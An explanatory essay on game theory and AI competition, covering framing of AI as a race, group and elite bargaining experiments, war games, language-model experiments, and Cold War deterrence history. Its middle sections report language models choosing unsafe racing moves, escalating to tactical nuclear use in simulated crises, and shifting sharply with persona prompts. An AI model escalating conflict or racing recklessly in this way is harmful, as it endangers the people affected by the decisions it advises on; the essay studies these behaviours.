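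Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the danger of talking about a race from the dangers of having one and of somebody winning it. They argued that the talk could create a climate of fear that makes it harder for countries to discuss safety or share the benefits of AI, even if nobody was racing yet. It could also start a real race, in which developers would cut corners and the winner might gain too much power. They recommended that researchers and politicians instead describe AI as a shared project for the common good.

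The labelling experiments make the second step plausible. A government that hears its rival talk about winning may reasonably conclude that the rival is less likely to hold back. In a stag hunt, this makes the government less willing to hold back too, and if it also starts talking about winning, the rival draws the same conclusion about it. This is how the spiral in Baliga and Sjöström's model works. But changing the words would help only if they were causing the fear. A country that called AI a shared project while rapidly building up its military systems would not reassure anyone for long.

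Sometimes the word "race" is also accurate. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an opinion essay from the University of Cambridge, accepts that the leading AI companies are in something close to a zero-sum contest for market share. It objects to describing countries the same way, because for them AI is more like electricity, which can make many economies richer at once. Even for the companies, "zero-sum" goes a little too far, because their market shares must add up to 100 per cent but their profits have no fixed total, and a disaster could cost all of them money.

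The Bennett School essay is most useful on countries that aren't competing for first place. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components, and the data centres, chips and networks behind AI depend on suppliers in many countries. A government that thinks of AI as an arms race between America and China is likely to think its only decision is which side to join. The essay recommends that it instead identify where it depends on a single supplier, support open models and use public contracts to build up its own firms. It cites Vietnam, which backs a national company while encouraging talent, data and computing power to move across its borders.

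In the Wall Street and Community games, the two players and their two choices were the same under both names. When people call AI a race, they also decide who counts as a player and what the players can do, an effect the laboratory studies didn't test. A modeller who accepts the description will leave Vietnam and its options out of the payoff table.

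## Groups, officials and AI systems in simulated conflicts

The students in the Wall Street and Community games decided alone, and most had probably never negotiated for anyone but themselves. The cabinets and company boards that decide how fast to develop AI act as groups. Their members have often spent decades in politics or business, and some now ask AI systems for advice. Any of these differences could make the students a poor guide to how cabinets and boards behave.

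### Three heads are more competitive than one

In a typical experiment, two teams of three students play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each team talks in its own room, agrees on a choice and shares what it earns. Other students play the same game one-on-one. In *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003), Tim Wildschut, Brad Pinter and colleagues pooled 130 comparisons between groups and individuals and found that groups competed more. The average difference was about 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. If competitiveness follows a bell curve, about 78 per cent of groups are more competitive than the average individual.

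Majority voting can't explain why teams are more selfish than individuals. If 30 per cent of people are free riders, as in the public-goods experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, and each team of three follows its majority, free riders would control only about 22 per cent of teams. Teams would then be slightly less selfish than individuals. Talking within the team, or facing another team, must change what people want or expect.

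Wildschut and colleagues attribute the effect to greed and fear. Members of a team can encourage each other to take the larger payoff and tell themselves they are doing it for the others. They also expect another team to be more aggressive than a single person would be, so they protect themselves. Fear alone can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt, even though the players have no greedy motive to defect, as they do in a prisoner's dilemma.

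Chester Insko, John Schopler and colleagues tried to separate greed from fear in 1990 by adding a third option, withdrawal, which guaranteed a middling payoff. Suppose withdrawing from the textbook game is worth 2 whatever the other side does. A team that expects its opponent to cooperate and wants to exploit it should defect to get 5. A team that would like to cooperate but expects to be cheated should withdraw, because 2 is better than the 0 or 1 it would otherwise get. Teams chose both defection and withdrawal more often than individuals did, so both motives seem to play a part. Countries in an AI race can't withdraw in this way, since a rival's lead affects them whether or not they compete. A government that is afraid can therefore only race, and from outside it looks the same as one that is greedy.

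The group effect was smaller against an opponent programmed to reciprocate than against one that always cooperated, so teams were less exploitative when the opponent would retaliate. The effect was larger when the two sides could talk, because talking makes individuals much more cooperative but does less for groups. The 40-point gain from conversation in Sally's pooled studies may therefore overstate how much talks would increase cooperation between governments.

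John Kagel and Peter McGee (2016) found a more encouraging pattern when the same people played for longer. In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, teams of two at first cooperated less than individuals, as the psychologists would expect, but soon cooperated more. Teams came to cooperate more because, as their recorded conversations show, the partners worked out that cooperating would earn them more, expected the other team to work this out too, and planned to defect near the end. This was careful self-interest rather than goodwill, and it would be less help in an AI race that both sides thought was nearly over.

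### Do officials play differently?

Models of international bargaining usually assume that experienced negotiators are more self-interested and more rational than the public. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining*, Brad LeVeck, Alex Hughes and colleagues (2014) tested this by having 102 policy and business leaders play the ultimatum game. The leaders had an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy. They were more likely than students or members of the public to refuse low offers. Leaders with more experience tended to demand more.

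The leaders therefore behaved less like purely selfish players than the students did. This doesn't make them easier to deal with. A country that is behind in AI might reject an agreement that leaves it better off than a race would, because the leading country's share is too large. Self-interest could also explain the leaders' behaviour. People who negotiate for a living profit from a reputation for refusing bad offers, and these leaders may have carried the habit into an anonymous game where it earned them nothing. Large stakes might also change their behaviour, as they did among the Indian villagers in the experiment by Andersen and colleagues.

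Politicians don't seem more consistent than other people either. For *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than other citizens to keep funding a failing project because they had already spent a lot on it, and to stick to whichever policy the researchers described as the status quo. They also responded differently to the same risks when the researchers reworded them. A consistent player would ignore past spending and wording. If leaders have these habits, a government could continue an AI race after its own reasons for racing had gone.

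Still, officials may react to a change of circumstances much as the public does. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared how political elites and ordinary citizens responded to the same experimental treatments, using 162 pairs of results. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate the differences. Many of the gaps in attitudes come from elites' demographic traits, such as sex and education, rather than from their expertise. So an experiment on students can't show how often a foreign minister would cooperate, but it may show whether better inspection would make her more willing to.

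### War games about an AI race

Some researchers have asked people to act out an AI crisis. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, teams play the US and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They decide what to research and what policies to adopt, and facilitators work out the consequences.

The facilitators drew lessons from 43 games over four years. Races between teams often made the situation unstable. Players frequently negotiated international agreements but then had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity was very important, since a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These lessons are based on the facilitators' experience, and they may remember dramatic collapses better than dull successes. Competing states and companies are built into the game, so it can show how people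 handle a race but not how likely a race is.

RAND has run the larger series, the Day After AGI exercises, in which participants act as the American president's senior national security advisers and respond to a crisis over two hours. By the autumn of 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had run nine scenarios 52 times, for more than 1,400 hours of playing time, which works out at about 13 players per session. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and people from industry.

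*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise closest to the race models. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China has begun a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has passed what it considers the threshold for AGI and asks the government for support. Over six runs, players disagreed about what to do because they weighed the risks differently. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

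Players' views of what a first-mover advantage would bring also affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. This roughly fits the rational-actor premise. The countries in Abraham and colleagues' model likewise weigh the value of coming first against the harm from haste. Two players with the same briefing could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either being more rational or more hostile. A committee that included both might still struggle to hold a consistent position.

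The exercise can't test what China would do, however, because everyone advised the American president and the scenario's writers chose China's move in advance. The players saw only the column of the payoff table in which the rival races, yet some of them asked for an agreement. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers another scenario, in which China stirs up Americans' anger about AI and job losses and then attacks AI infrastructure. Seven sessions of that game gave RAND ideas about how to respond to a hostile China, but the script had already made China hostile.

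The format has spread to other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played members of a cabinet. The sessions involved the right people, but they were meant to prepare officials for emergencies, and nobody varied one condition while holding the others constant.

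Breakwater, a newer RAND game, is directly about attacks. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, and how beliefs about when AGI will arrive affect its tolerance for risk. Katzke and Futerman predicted such attacks from the assumption that states want to survive. A game could help test their reasoning, for instance by telling some players that AGI is a year away and others that it is ten years away. The percentage of games that end in an attack would be much weaker evidence about the real world, because the designers decide what an attacker loses and how likely the attack is to work. Players also know that nobody will die if they get it wrong, which may make them bolder than real leaders have been.

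### Language models in the AI race

Researchers can test Amadae's warning that developers are building AI systems as strategic rational actors by having the systems play games. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the two-player race that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with people. Seven models, each playing against itself, produced 60 complete records of play apiece, which the researchers compared with 340 human records.

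Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the rate varied widely among AI models. It was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, and three models from Google's Gemini family ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

The evolutionary model behind the experiment predicts that players will choose Unsafe about 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk of a setback is 10 per cent, 98 per cent of the time when it is 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time when it is 90 per cent. People hardly reacted to the risk. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in almost every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its overall Unsafe rate of 33 per cent suggests that it also played safe at 60 per cent, where the model predicts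 Unsafe.

Given the expected earnings in this race, that happens to be the best policy for two players who always make the same choice, but a selfish individual could do better. At 60 per cent, a player who made one unsafe choice in nine rounds against a rival who was always safe would expect about 103 units instead of 59. Claude Opus 5 did not try for that gain. It is hard to call this cooperation, though, because the model may simply have matched its choice to the risk given in its instructions. Both players were copies of the same model, so their choices would have matched even if neither had considered the other.

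Other models were less like people, in different ways. The rival's previous move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. GPT-5-nano barely responded to that move and responded more to whether it was ahead or behind. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but Pham and colleagues found nothing that predicted its choices well.

People also differed from one another much more than copies of most models did. A computer program found 11 common patterns of play, and humans showed all of them. About 13 per cent of all the records, including half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of the patterns. Three patterns accounted for 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records. The similarity between copies could matter if several governments took advice from the same model. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms race, fear spreads because governments differ in how much risk they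 will tolerate. Identical advisers might reduce that variation and stop the fear from spreading if they were cautious. If the governments all used one of the Gemini models in this experiment, they might all race from the start.

In races with three to five players, adding competitors didn't steadily increase unsafe play, although it usually does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these results don't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

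These results assume that the models understood the game, but a separate test found one model that clearly didn't. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent of the time. Its choices in the game could also depend on which of two arbitrary letters stood for Safe. Such a model isn't a rational actor of any kind, even if its moves look sensible. The test didn't cover the seven models in the main comparison, which include much more capable systems.

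### A dilemma with a story and without one

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) cover a wider range of games in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each based on one of six standard games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival makes the same choice. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up deployment, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits.

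The researchers tested 15 models, mostly by having each model play both sides. The models reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff in 61 per cent of scenarios. Five of them show how much the figures vary:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 87% |
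| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 54% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 77% |

A textbook player would never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and could reasonably choose either option in a stag hunt. Gemini 3 Flash comes closest to an optimistic version of this player, since it usually defects when defecting is dominant and usually cooperates when cooperation is an equilibrium. Grok 4.1 Fast resembles the suspicious players in pessimistic models of the AI race.

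GPT-5.2's behavior was stranger, because it cooperated almost twice as often in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rational choice in theory is to defect, as in the stag hunt, where cooperation can be the best reply. Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models also cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. Perhaps the models treated the prisoner's dilemma stories as a choice between right and wrong, and the stag hunt stories as a gamble. If so, they were responding more to the subject of the story than to the structure of the game.

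The models' choices without the story support this guess. When Cobben and colleagues gave them only the payoffs of the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models made the textbook choice 91 per cent of the time on average. Even with the story left in, adding the numerical payoffs moved many models towards the equilibrium. Across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, equilibrium play rose by about 8 percentage points, and the models reached the highest combined payoff about 11 points less often. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, barely changed.

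An adviser that cooperates may not be doing its job. The defence minister in the scenario says that his best outcome would be to speed up while the rival holds back. A model that recommends limits has given some weight to the rival's welfare, or to everybody else's, which he didn't ask it to do. Sen would have recognised this as a possible commitment, but a real minister might switch to a more compliant model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one of the 15 models tested, also wrote the scenarios and judged whether they were realistic, so they may reflect how one model portrays a dilemma. As a partial check, two people classified 30 scenarios from the text alone and agreed on 26.

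Cobben and colleagues then tried five remedies on six of the models, such as letting the players exchange messages or sign contracts. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side worked best, raising the share of best combined outcomes by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, though, messages increased the share of crashes from 6 to 26 per cent, and contracts increased it to 38 per cent. When told that the other side would swerve, models often drove straight. That is the best reply to a driver who swerves, but the models did not allow for the other side reasoning the same way, which leads to a crash.

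### Models with nuclear weapons

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, describes simulations in which a single language model controlled eight fictional countries over two simulated weeks. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a "base" version of GPT-4, which lacked the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times in each of three starting situations. All five models escalated to some extent, often by building up arms, even when the simulation began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from the base version. All of these models are now several generations old.

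For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between America and China in teams, and asked language models to simulate the same teams. Humans and models agreed on many of the broad choices but differed on particular actions, including how much force to use. When the models wrote out the discussions within a team, the simulated members agreed with each other to an absurd degree, so the simulations missed whatever makes real groups more competitive than individuals. Describing all the players as pacifists, or as "aggressive sociopaths", made no significant difference to the result.

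In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model signalled what it would do before choosing an action, so it could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, although all-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model chose any of the options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 was restrained when a game had no announced end but became far more aggressive when it had a deadline, much as people stop cooperating near the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

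These models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed and how credible their own threats were, as Schelling said nuclear powers should. But Schelling expected threats to work because both sides want to avoid disaster and will sometimes back down to do so. Threats are therefore useless against a player that never backs down.

Payne's result depends partly on the game. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, both played by AI. At first, the players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words, and they avoided war. They did so again after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the designers then told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

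The designers ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the missing objective or the missing menu explains the difference from Payne. Chance is a poor explanation, because if the true rate of nuclear use in their first version had been 95 per cent, even three peaceful runs in a row would have happened only about once in 8,000 attempts. Two other writers in the same publication blame the texts that models learn from, which contain a great deal about deterrence and coercion and much less about calming a crisis down. The objective and the texts could both be part of the explanation, if models learn the arguments for escalation in training and the objective determines whether they use them.

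In the experiments behind *AI as Strategist* (2026), even AI models that were aware of the risks of escalation could be drawn into moves and countermoves that led towards conflict. The leaders in Baliga and Sjöström's model have the same problem. The AI models also made dozens of moves a day, which would leave human leaders little time to intervene.

### Who writes the instructions?

Amadae's claim is too simple to describe how these systems behave. Some cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas almost every time, unlike any textbook player, and others defect almost every time, which a random sample of people would not do. They differ from one another more than most human groups do in this kind of experiment, but many of them are sensitive to how their task is described.

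Pham and colleagues measured this by giving the models characters to play. Moving from the most cautious character to the most daring one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, the human players' choices in the separate gambling task hardly predicted how they raced. The 2026 models also responded far more to the characters than the 2024 models had to being called pacifists or sociopaths. The games and instructions were quite different, so this may not be a trend.

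A model's advice about an AI race could depend heavily on how an official poses the question. She might describe two frightened countries, the accident they both want to avoid and what each would do if it trusted the other, or she might send a payoff table in which racing is the dominant strategy. Based on Cobben and colleagues' figures, most models given the table would advise her to race. She could easily mistake this advice for independent support for racing, although it follows from the numbers she entered.

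## What the nuclear age shows about rational adversaries

Officials could ask RAND to analyze a payoff table long before they could ask a language model. People who argue about AI often treat the Cold War as a test of game theory. Some say the two superpowers kept the peace through their calculations, and others say they survived in spite of them. Both groups assume that the people in charge of nuclear weapons were following the theory.

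### How far game theory guided policy

In *The Trap*, Adam Curtis argues that game theory produced America's nuclear strategy, and that the strategists took the absence of a Soviet attack as proof that the theory was right. He also attributes the theory's assumption that players distrust each other to John Nash's paranoid schizophrenia, but Nash defined his equilibrium in 1950, about nine years before he fell ill.

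Amadae argues more carefully that by the 1970s nuclear deterrence and game theory had become a single body of thought, which pushed America away from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the policy most people believe it has. Under MAD, each side keeps enough weapons to destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, and uses them only to retaliate. Amadae says the real policy is Nuclear Utilization Targeting Selection (NUTS), which means being ready to use nuclear weapons first, to fight at every level and to win.

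In her explanation, a player who cares only about consequences can't credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. Suppose the Soviet Union has just destroyed America's cities. Retaliating would kill millions of people and bring nobody back, so such a player would not do it. Soviet leaders can work this out in advance, so the threat doesn't deter them. Amadae compares this to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which you win a million dollars if you intend today to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You get the money before you drink, so tomorrow you will have no reason to drink, and since you know this, you can't form the intention. On her account, strategists concluded that only a plan to win a nuclear war could make the threat believable.

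Game theory doesn't require that conclusion. If an attacker would gain *G* from an unanswered strike and lose *L* from an answered one, and *r* is the chance of an answer, then attacking is a bad bet whenever

*r* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If losing one's own cities is a thousand times as bad as victory is good, a one-in-a-thousand chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. No attacker could be that sure that a grieving president or a surviving submarine captain would hold fire. Schelling based his account of deterrence on this remaining risk, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Amadae herself exempts Schelling, Robert Jervis and Steven Brams as people fluent in game theory who wanted nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack and hoped to reduce them in stages. If experts in game theory took both sides in the debate over nuclear strategy, the theory can't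 have settled it.

The historian Paul Erickson tells a less tidy story in *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015). Military sponsors hoped for solutions to tactical problems and got few they could use. The payoff matrix spread anyway as a convenient way to set out a problem, and people with very different aims used it. In the 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose job was to limit weapons, paid for work by Robert Aumann and other mathematicians on bargaining between sides that don't know each other's strength. In a passage about the agency that Amadae quotes, Erickson and several co-authors say that the prisoner's dilemma became "a key theoretical framework" for thinking about the bomb.

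RAND's strategists played down game theory's influence. Albert Wohlstetter led the organisation's most influential study, finished in 1954, which showed that a surprise attack could destroy much of America's bomber force on the ground. The study compared the costs and weaknesses of different bases and didn't depend on solving a game. In *Sin and Games in America* (1964), Wohlstetter wrote that critics had greatly exaggerated the role of game theory in such work. His colleague Bernard Brodie thought the mathematics was of limited use, and valued the theory mainly as a reminder that an enemy reacts. Schelling complained in 1960 that there was little theory of deterrence to apply.

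The record mostly supports what these men said, though they had a reason to say it, since their critics were accusing them of amorality. Von Neumann, who knew more game theory than anyone, favoured attacking the Soviet Union early, and no president took his advice. Schelling had more influence, but through prose. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy read a paper by Schelling arguing that if America used nuclear weapons there, it should use them to bargain and not to win a battle. Schelling also promoted the idea of a direct line between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up in 1963.

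RAND also published an early warning against the rational-actor premise, a 1977 report by Jack Snyder. Amadae cites the report as evidence that the American security state was a model rational actor, but Snyder's main concern was that Soviet leaders might not be one. He argued that their history and institutions had given them their own way of thinking about war, so American plans for a limited nuclear exchange might fail because Soviet leaders would not keep to the limits.

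### Did deterrence work?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the superpowers never fought each other directly. This is the main evidence that deterrence works, but it is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in 1949, 77 years before 2026. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would be about 46 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would still be nearly 10 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore consistent with a level of risk that no sensible government would choose.

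Comparing many crises helps a little. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett's *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984) examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state tried to deter an attack on another, and counted 31 successes. Whether the defender had nuclear weapons made little difference, while its trade and military ties with the threatened country mattered more. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases and rejected most of them, often because they saw no good evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack.

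Lebow and Stein preferred close studies of particular crises, in which they found leaders ignoring threats that should have stopped them. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected in 1989 that such studies select cases where deterrence failed. Suppose that 1,000 governments are tempted to attack and deterrence stops 950 of them. A scholar who studies only the 50 crises that remain will conclude that deterrence never works. Achen and Snidal were right about the sampling, but case studies can still show how leaders reason once a crisis has begun, and in a nuclear crisis that may be what matters most.

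Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who ran many prisoner's dilemma experiments, argued in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) that strategists who calculate expected payoffs need a probability of nuclear war but have no series of past cases from which to estimate one. The number they use therefore reflects their attitude, even though it looks like a measurement. He also thought that strategists took the enemy's hostility as given, so they never asked what might reduce it, and that they left out conscience because it would spoil the calculation. He saw the prisoner's dilemma as proof that prudent self-interest is an inadequate guide for either side.

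His point about probability also applies to much of the AI debate, including the worked examples that put the risk of catastrophe at 15 or 20 per cent. Such numbers are useful for working out what follows from a belief, but they aren't evidence that the belief is right.

### The missile crisis

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers considered an air strike and an invasion, but he chose a naval blockade. He announced it on 22 October, and Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. On 28 October the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise that America would not invade Cuba. Kennedy had also secretly promised to take American missiles out of Turkey.

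The rational-actor premise explains much of this. America had far more weapons that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had that could reach America, so missiles in Cuba were an inexpensive way to narrow the gap and protect an ally. The blockade used America's naval strength near its own coast and left Khrushchev to decide whether to shoot. He backed away from a war he would have lost. Many textbooks present the crisis as a game of Chicken in which he swerved.

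The secret trade does not fit that picture. In a single round of Chicken, mutual concession is not an equilibrium, yet both men conceded something. Kennedy's circle hid the Turkish half of the bargain for years, so a generation of officials learned from the crisis that firmness wins. A richer model of bargaining could include the trade, but the strategists who drew that lesson had the wrong facts.

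Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, used the crisis to attack the idea that a state is one player. In *Essence of Decision* (1971) he set two other accounts beside the rational one. In his organisational account, governments act through bodies that follow routines. This explains why, after the Soviet Union had shipped the missiles in great secrecy, its crews built the sites as they did at home, uncamouflaged and in a layout that American photo analysts recognised. In his political account, a government's action results from bargaining among officials who want different things. After China shot down a U-2 in September, American officials argued over whether to risk flights across western Cuba, and for more than a month no plane flew directly over the area where the missiles were being installed.

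Allison's accounts are most useful for explaining 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow, and another American plane strayed over Siberia. By some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine under pressure from American depth charges wanted to prepare his nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer talked him out of it. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev chose any of this. The Americans also did not know that Soviet forces on the island already had nearly a hundred smaller nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

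Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma best explains how the crisis began. In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to make itself safer make its rivals less safe, so they arm in turn and everyone ends up worse off. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. He had argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders tend to see their own weapons as obviously defensive and assume that others do too. American officials regarded the missiles in Turkey as protection for an ally and the missiles in Cuba as a threat. Khrushchev could have said the same with the countries reversed.

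A threat may produce the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. In *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), Lebow and Stein argued that American efforts at deterrence before the Cuban missile crisis, including boasts about nuclear superiority, helped provoke Khrushchev. Kennedy publicly warned him against putting offensive missiles in Cuba only in September 1962, months after Khrushchev had decided to do so. Lebow and Stein thought the crisis ended because both leaders feared war and each came to understand what the other needed. In their view, the existence of nuclear weapons made leaders cautious, but using them to make threats often made matters worse.

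It seems useful to separate the rational-actor premise's assumptions about preferences from its assumptions about expectations. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both ranked nuclear war last and acted accordingly once they saw it coming. The assumptions about expectations failed, because each misjudged what the other would do until very late, and neither fully controlled his own side.

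### Promises kept and broken

The superpowers agreed to some arms control, which shows that rational adversaries can do more than race. The agreements they reached depended heavily on what each could observe of the other's weapons.

In 1958 America, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and set off dozens of bombs within a few months. Negotiators then failed to agree on a full ban, because America wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground tests and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that America would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Eight weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's borders,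 so the treaty needed no inspections.

The signatories kept to the treaty, but it restricted them little. America and the Soviet Union each conducted more tests underground after it than they had conducted in total before it. France and China didn't sign and tested in the open air. Still, the treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout, which harmed everybody. The two superpowers agreed to it within a year of the missile crisis, while each suspected the other of wanting to dominate the world.

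The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 went further, without a treaty or inspectors. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that America would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from around the world and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same, and eight days later Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service.

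This is close to the unilateral pause that Irving proposed for AI companies, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. A coup against Gorbachev had just failed, his country was breaking up, and both governments feared losing control of the weapons scattered across it. Bush also gave up weapons that his generals no longer much wanted. Both sides therefore feared the same accident and had little temptation to cheat. American officials later complained that Russia had not fully kept its commitments, but without inspections no one could settle the matter.

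The Soviet Union's breach of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is the standard example of a broken promise. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention, which had no inspection system, and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it under Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

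Cheating therefore went on for about 15 years before the other side had firm evidence. In the repeated game described earlier, if a victim learns of cheating only after 15 rounds, cooperation is rational only for players who value each round at more than 95 per cent of the one before, and few governments are that patient. Whether the Soviet Union cheated from ambition or fear is less clear. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that America was secretly cheating too, and the convention gave them no way to check, so the facts fit a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

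The Soviet Union broke another 1972 agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, by building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk. It was dealing with the same rival in both cases, but a radar is much harder to hide than a fermenter, and American satellites spotted this one in 1983. Soviet officials admitted the breach in 1989, and they dismantled the radar.

### Reagan and *The Day After*

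The Center for Humane Technology's hosts credit *The Day After*, a film showing a nuclear attack on Kansas, with opening Reagan's eyes. Reagan saw it at Camp David on 10 October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". About 100 million Americans watched it on television on 20 November.

He went on to conclude that America must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which gives less support to the hosts. A few days after the broadcast, new American missiles arrived in West Germany as planned. Reagan had also disliked nuclear weapons for years. In April 1982 he said publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in March 1983 he proposed a defence that he hoped would make nuclear missiles obsolete.

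His tone towards Moscow did soften. In a speech in January 1984 he imagined an ordinary American couple and an ordinary Soviet couple chatting in a waiting room. The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that the change came before Gorbachev took power, and that the film contributed to it. But she named other causes from autumn 1983, including a briefing on America's nuclear war plan and a NATO exercise, Able Archer, that seems to have alarmed Soviet intelligence. On 18 November Reagan wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that America ought to tell them nobody intended one, which is Jervis's point about the security dilemma and isn't in the film.

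The film moved Reagan, but there is no good evidence that it changed his policy by itself, and the missile treaty of 1987 also needed a Soviet leader who wanted it. The director, Nicholas Meyer, has called it a myth that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the treaty, though the story remains popular.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang tried to apply deterrence to AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states keep one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage.

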